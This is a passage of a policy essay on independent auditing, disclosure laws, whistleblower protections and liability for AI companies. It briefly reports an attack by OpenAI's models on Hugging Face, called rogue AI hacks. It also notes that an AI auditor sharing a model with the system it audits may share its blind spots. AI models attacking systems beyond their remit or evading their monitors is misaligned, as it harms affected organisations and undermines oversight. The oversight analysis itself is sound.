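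Frontier AI is harder to evaluate consistently. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, but two evaluators who ask whether a model would deceive its developers may reasonably choose different tests and get different answers. A bonus for matching the other evaluator would reward agreement, which might have little to do with accuracy. The company may also have changed the model between the two tests.

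There are also few AI evaluators to choose from. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the organisations specialising in outside safety evaluations of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. These organisations also focus on different risks, so a lottery might assign experts on deception to assess the risk of biological weapons.

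Paying evaluators from a central fund would be easier to copy than assigning them at random. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator, but they recommend none of these because there is little evidence on which works. With central funding, evaluators would still need a company's permission to see its next model.

An AI auditor can also lack independence in a way that pollution auditors never did. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an AI system and the AI that audits it may share an underlying model, and therefore its blind spots. Suppose each misses a certain fault 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the fault 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

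0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5%, more than five times as high. Paying the auditor from a central fund would not change this.

### Access and accreditation

Even an independent auditor needs enough access to find problems. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on audits in fields such as finance, food safety and health care, and concluded that lack of access was the greatest weakness of AI auditing. One audit of HireVue's hiring software covered the documentation for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue also made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results.

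All 13 audit systems that Raji and colleagues compared give auditors some access to confidential information, although companies often object that such access would expose trade secrets. A company can also let auditors test a system without handing over a copy, as face recognition vendors do for tests by a US government institute.

Auditors may miss a lot when the company being audited decides what they see. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that found PwC's monitoring audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. The timing of inspections also matters. Patients at 205 English hospitals thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods, which made the inspections less informative.

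Auditors also need training and shared standards. In one study, food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Without shared standards, a company can choose an auditor whose methods suit it.

Raji and colleagues recommend accreditation, in which a professional body certifies auditors and can withdraw the certificate. They also want an oversight board that could punish misconduct, ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether auditors must rotate between clients. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. Its inspections seem to have driven some of the worse auditors out of the market.

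Auditors can display accreditation without doing better audits. Studies of licensing, a stricter system run by governments, have found mixed effects on quality, and several found that changing the requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference. Accreditation could easily fail in the same way if the accreditor counts auditors' qualifications but never repeats any of their work. Rotation also has a drawback, because new auditors know less about the company.

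Brundage and colleagues propose labeling audits with one of four levels of assurance, which would show readers how much an audit could have found and make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a thorough one. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2 uses more confidential information and looks at the whole company. Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would gain from more demand for audits, though these contributors also know the practical obstacles unusually well.

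### Ten recommendations from New York's audits

Gerchick and colleagues drew ten recommendations for future laws from the failures of Local Law 144.

| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| A central public repository and a standard web address | People could find audits without searching hundreds of websites |
| Preservation of old audits | Employers could not overwrite last year's results |
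| A standard machine-readable format | Readers could compare tools, versions and years |
| More protected groups | Audits would cover disability, age and pregnancy, for example |
| Greater access for auditors | Auditors could test more of the system than its inputs and outputs |
| Analysis of missing data | Audits would show how far the missing applicants could change the results |
| Clear explanations of pooled data, and realistic measures | Readers could see whose data an audit used and what happens at the cut-offs employers set |
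| Guidelines for overall conclusions | Auditors could not invent their own meaning of "passed" |
| Disclosure of internal governance | Readers would know who reviewed the results and who decides what to do about them |
| Actionable requirements and robust enforcement | Employers would have to register an audit before using a tool, and face visible penalties if they didn't |

The first three recommendations look cheap to carry out and would have saved the researchers a great deal of work. But a central repository would also help lawyers find bad results, which could encourage more employers to decide that the law doesn't cover them. The tenth recommendation is therefore probably the most important. Registration would help only if the agency also checked employers that had registered nothing.

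New York has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Complaints can be informative. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' next inspection results. But people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report some kinds of problem. An agency could use complaints to choose some of its targets and pick the rest at random.

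Guidelines for overall conclusions carry their own risk, because if a law sets a pass mark, auditors can look for data that lets a tool pass. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommendations would be hard to implement, and think even all ten would probably not be enough to make audits effective.

### Binding disclosure

Companies can revise voluntary safety frameworks whenever they like. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) limits this freedom by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification for any material change. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

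*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies know the most about their technology, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks what they say. As with Facebook's privacy programme, the company writes much of the standard, so it could write a framework so vague that it would be hard to violate. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make, and says the state needs stronger outside evaluation.

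New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
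|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration open; in force from January 2027 | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Document models; assess and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

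New York opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*), but it can't punish anyone under the Act until January. The office in charge made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*). Incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. This may make companies more candid, but the public will have to trust a very small office to read the reports and act on them.

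California's SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which was the law's first big test. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's law may have a similar gap, since it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident when the loss causes death or injury.

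The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their providers. By early December it had not announced any fines under these powers. It can fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than New York's $3 million.

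The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors. A company that doesn't want an evaluation might make little effort to find an assessor. Meta had not signed the code as of January 2026.

### Whistleblowers

Disclosure laws work only if somebody can tell when a company's disclosures are wrong, and employees are often best placed to notice. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

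As passed, this part of the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers that the company faked a safety test may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people covered and weakened the safeguards.

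SB 53 also protects the employees it covers only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list leaves out outside evaluators, even though evaluators such as METR rely on employees' help. Other whistleblower laws might still apply, but an employee shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether it is safe to answer an evaluator's question. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a simple improvement.

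An anonymous channel can become a ritual too. If nobody uses it, the company may have no problems, or its employees may not trust the channel. Regular staff surveys would help tell these apart.

### Liability for false claims

Consumer protection law lets governments punish companies that deceive the public, and securities law does the same for companies that mislead investors. These laws are a direct remedy for ethics washing, and they can apply to promises that no other law required the company to make.

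The penalties can be very large, as they were for Meta in New Mexico. Enforcers, unlike embedded evaluators, can also force companies to hand over evidence. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI the following month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

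On 15 November the California attorney general sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case has barely begun, so it shows only that a state is willing to bring such a claim.

Securities cases over AI have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about the technology. In March 2024, two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Claims about safety could lead to similar cases. Anthropic's stock market debut gives many more investors a reason to care whether its safety statements are accurate.

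In the signalling model, liability raises the expected cost of faking. It is also likely to make promises vaguer. A company's lawyers can replace "we test every model for dangerous capabilities" with "we are committed to responsible testing", which is nearly impossible to prove false. A company can also drop a promise, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. Deception law therefore works best alongside a duty to disclose specific facts. SB 53 combines the two by requiring safety frameworks and banning materially false statements about whether a company follows them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

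### Objections to mandatory rules

Mandatory rules can themselves produce box-ticking. Raji and colleagues cite accounting research in which overly detailed standards encouraged a "compliance mentality" and gave auditors less reason to develop the judgement they need in unusual cases. Restaurant hygiene grades led to grade inflation and took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. European privacy rules produced pop-ups that tired people out and did little for their privacy.

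These are good reasons to design rules carefully, but they do not show that leaving auditors to their own judgement is better. When Belgium adopted more specific rules for financial audits, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. Gujarat's old system was also mandatory and had become a ritual, but the researchers made it work much better by checking the results, without making the audit form longer. For AI, this suggests spending less effort on specifying what a report must contain and more on repeating some of its tests.

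Cost is the other common objection. One study estimated that complying with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron cost public companies an average of $2.2 million each. A similar cost could bankrupt a start-up, but it would be less than half of one percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the strictest duties in New York. A revenue threshold therefore answers much of the objection, though a small company can still build a dangerous system.

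Cheap audits can also waste money. The new audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, but plants had been paying for unreliable readings.

Companies also worry that publishing an audit will reveal trade secrets or lead to punishment for problems they are trying to fix. Raji and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which auditors register every report and the public sees a summary. Similarly, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, doesn't publish certain defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but it is less suitable for dangers that users need to know about immediately.

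### Vetoes, records and budgets inside companies

Even well-designed laws leave many decisions to companies, and outsiders often get involved too late to influence those decisions. A company can give its ethics or safety staff more power by requiring their approval before a launch. To stop executives from quietly ignoring a refusal, it could require them to put any override in writing and send their reasons to the board.

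No trial comparable to the one in Gujarat has tested such vetoes. The ethics workers who described approval committees to Ali and colleagues mostly liked the committees, and Kalev and colleagues found that diversity programmes worked better when someone had clear responsibility. Both findings are encouraging, but neither shows that a veto makes products safer. A veto can also become a formality if reviewers see only the easy cases or learn that refusing a launch will harm their careers.

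Published records would help outsiders tell whether a veto is real. A company could report each year how many products its staff reviewed, changed and refused, and how often executives overruled them. It could describe the refused products after a delay, once competitors had less to gain from the details.

The number of products an ethics review refuses is, by itself, weak evidence of the review's effect. Suppose one company reviews 200 products and refuses none, but requires changes to 70 of them and makes those changes before launch. Another refuses ten, and its executives overrule all ten refusals. The first company's review has more effect. A company could also inflate its number of refusals by submitting proposals it never intended to launch. An outside auditor could make this harder by choosing a fifth of the records at random and asking the engineers what happened to each product.

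A protected budget makes it harder for executives to weaken a team without openly closing it. Reports about OpenAI's superalignment team suggest that announcing a budget is not enough. OpenAI could have allowed only the board to reduce the team's allocation of computing power, and published how much the team requested and received each quarter. Even then, the team could spend its whole budget on research that never affects a product, so the company would also need to report what the product teams did with the results.
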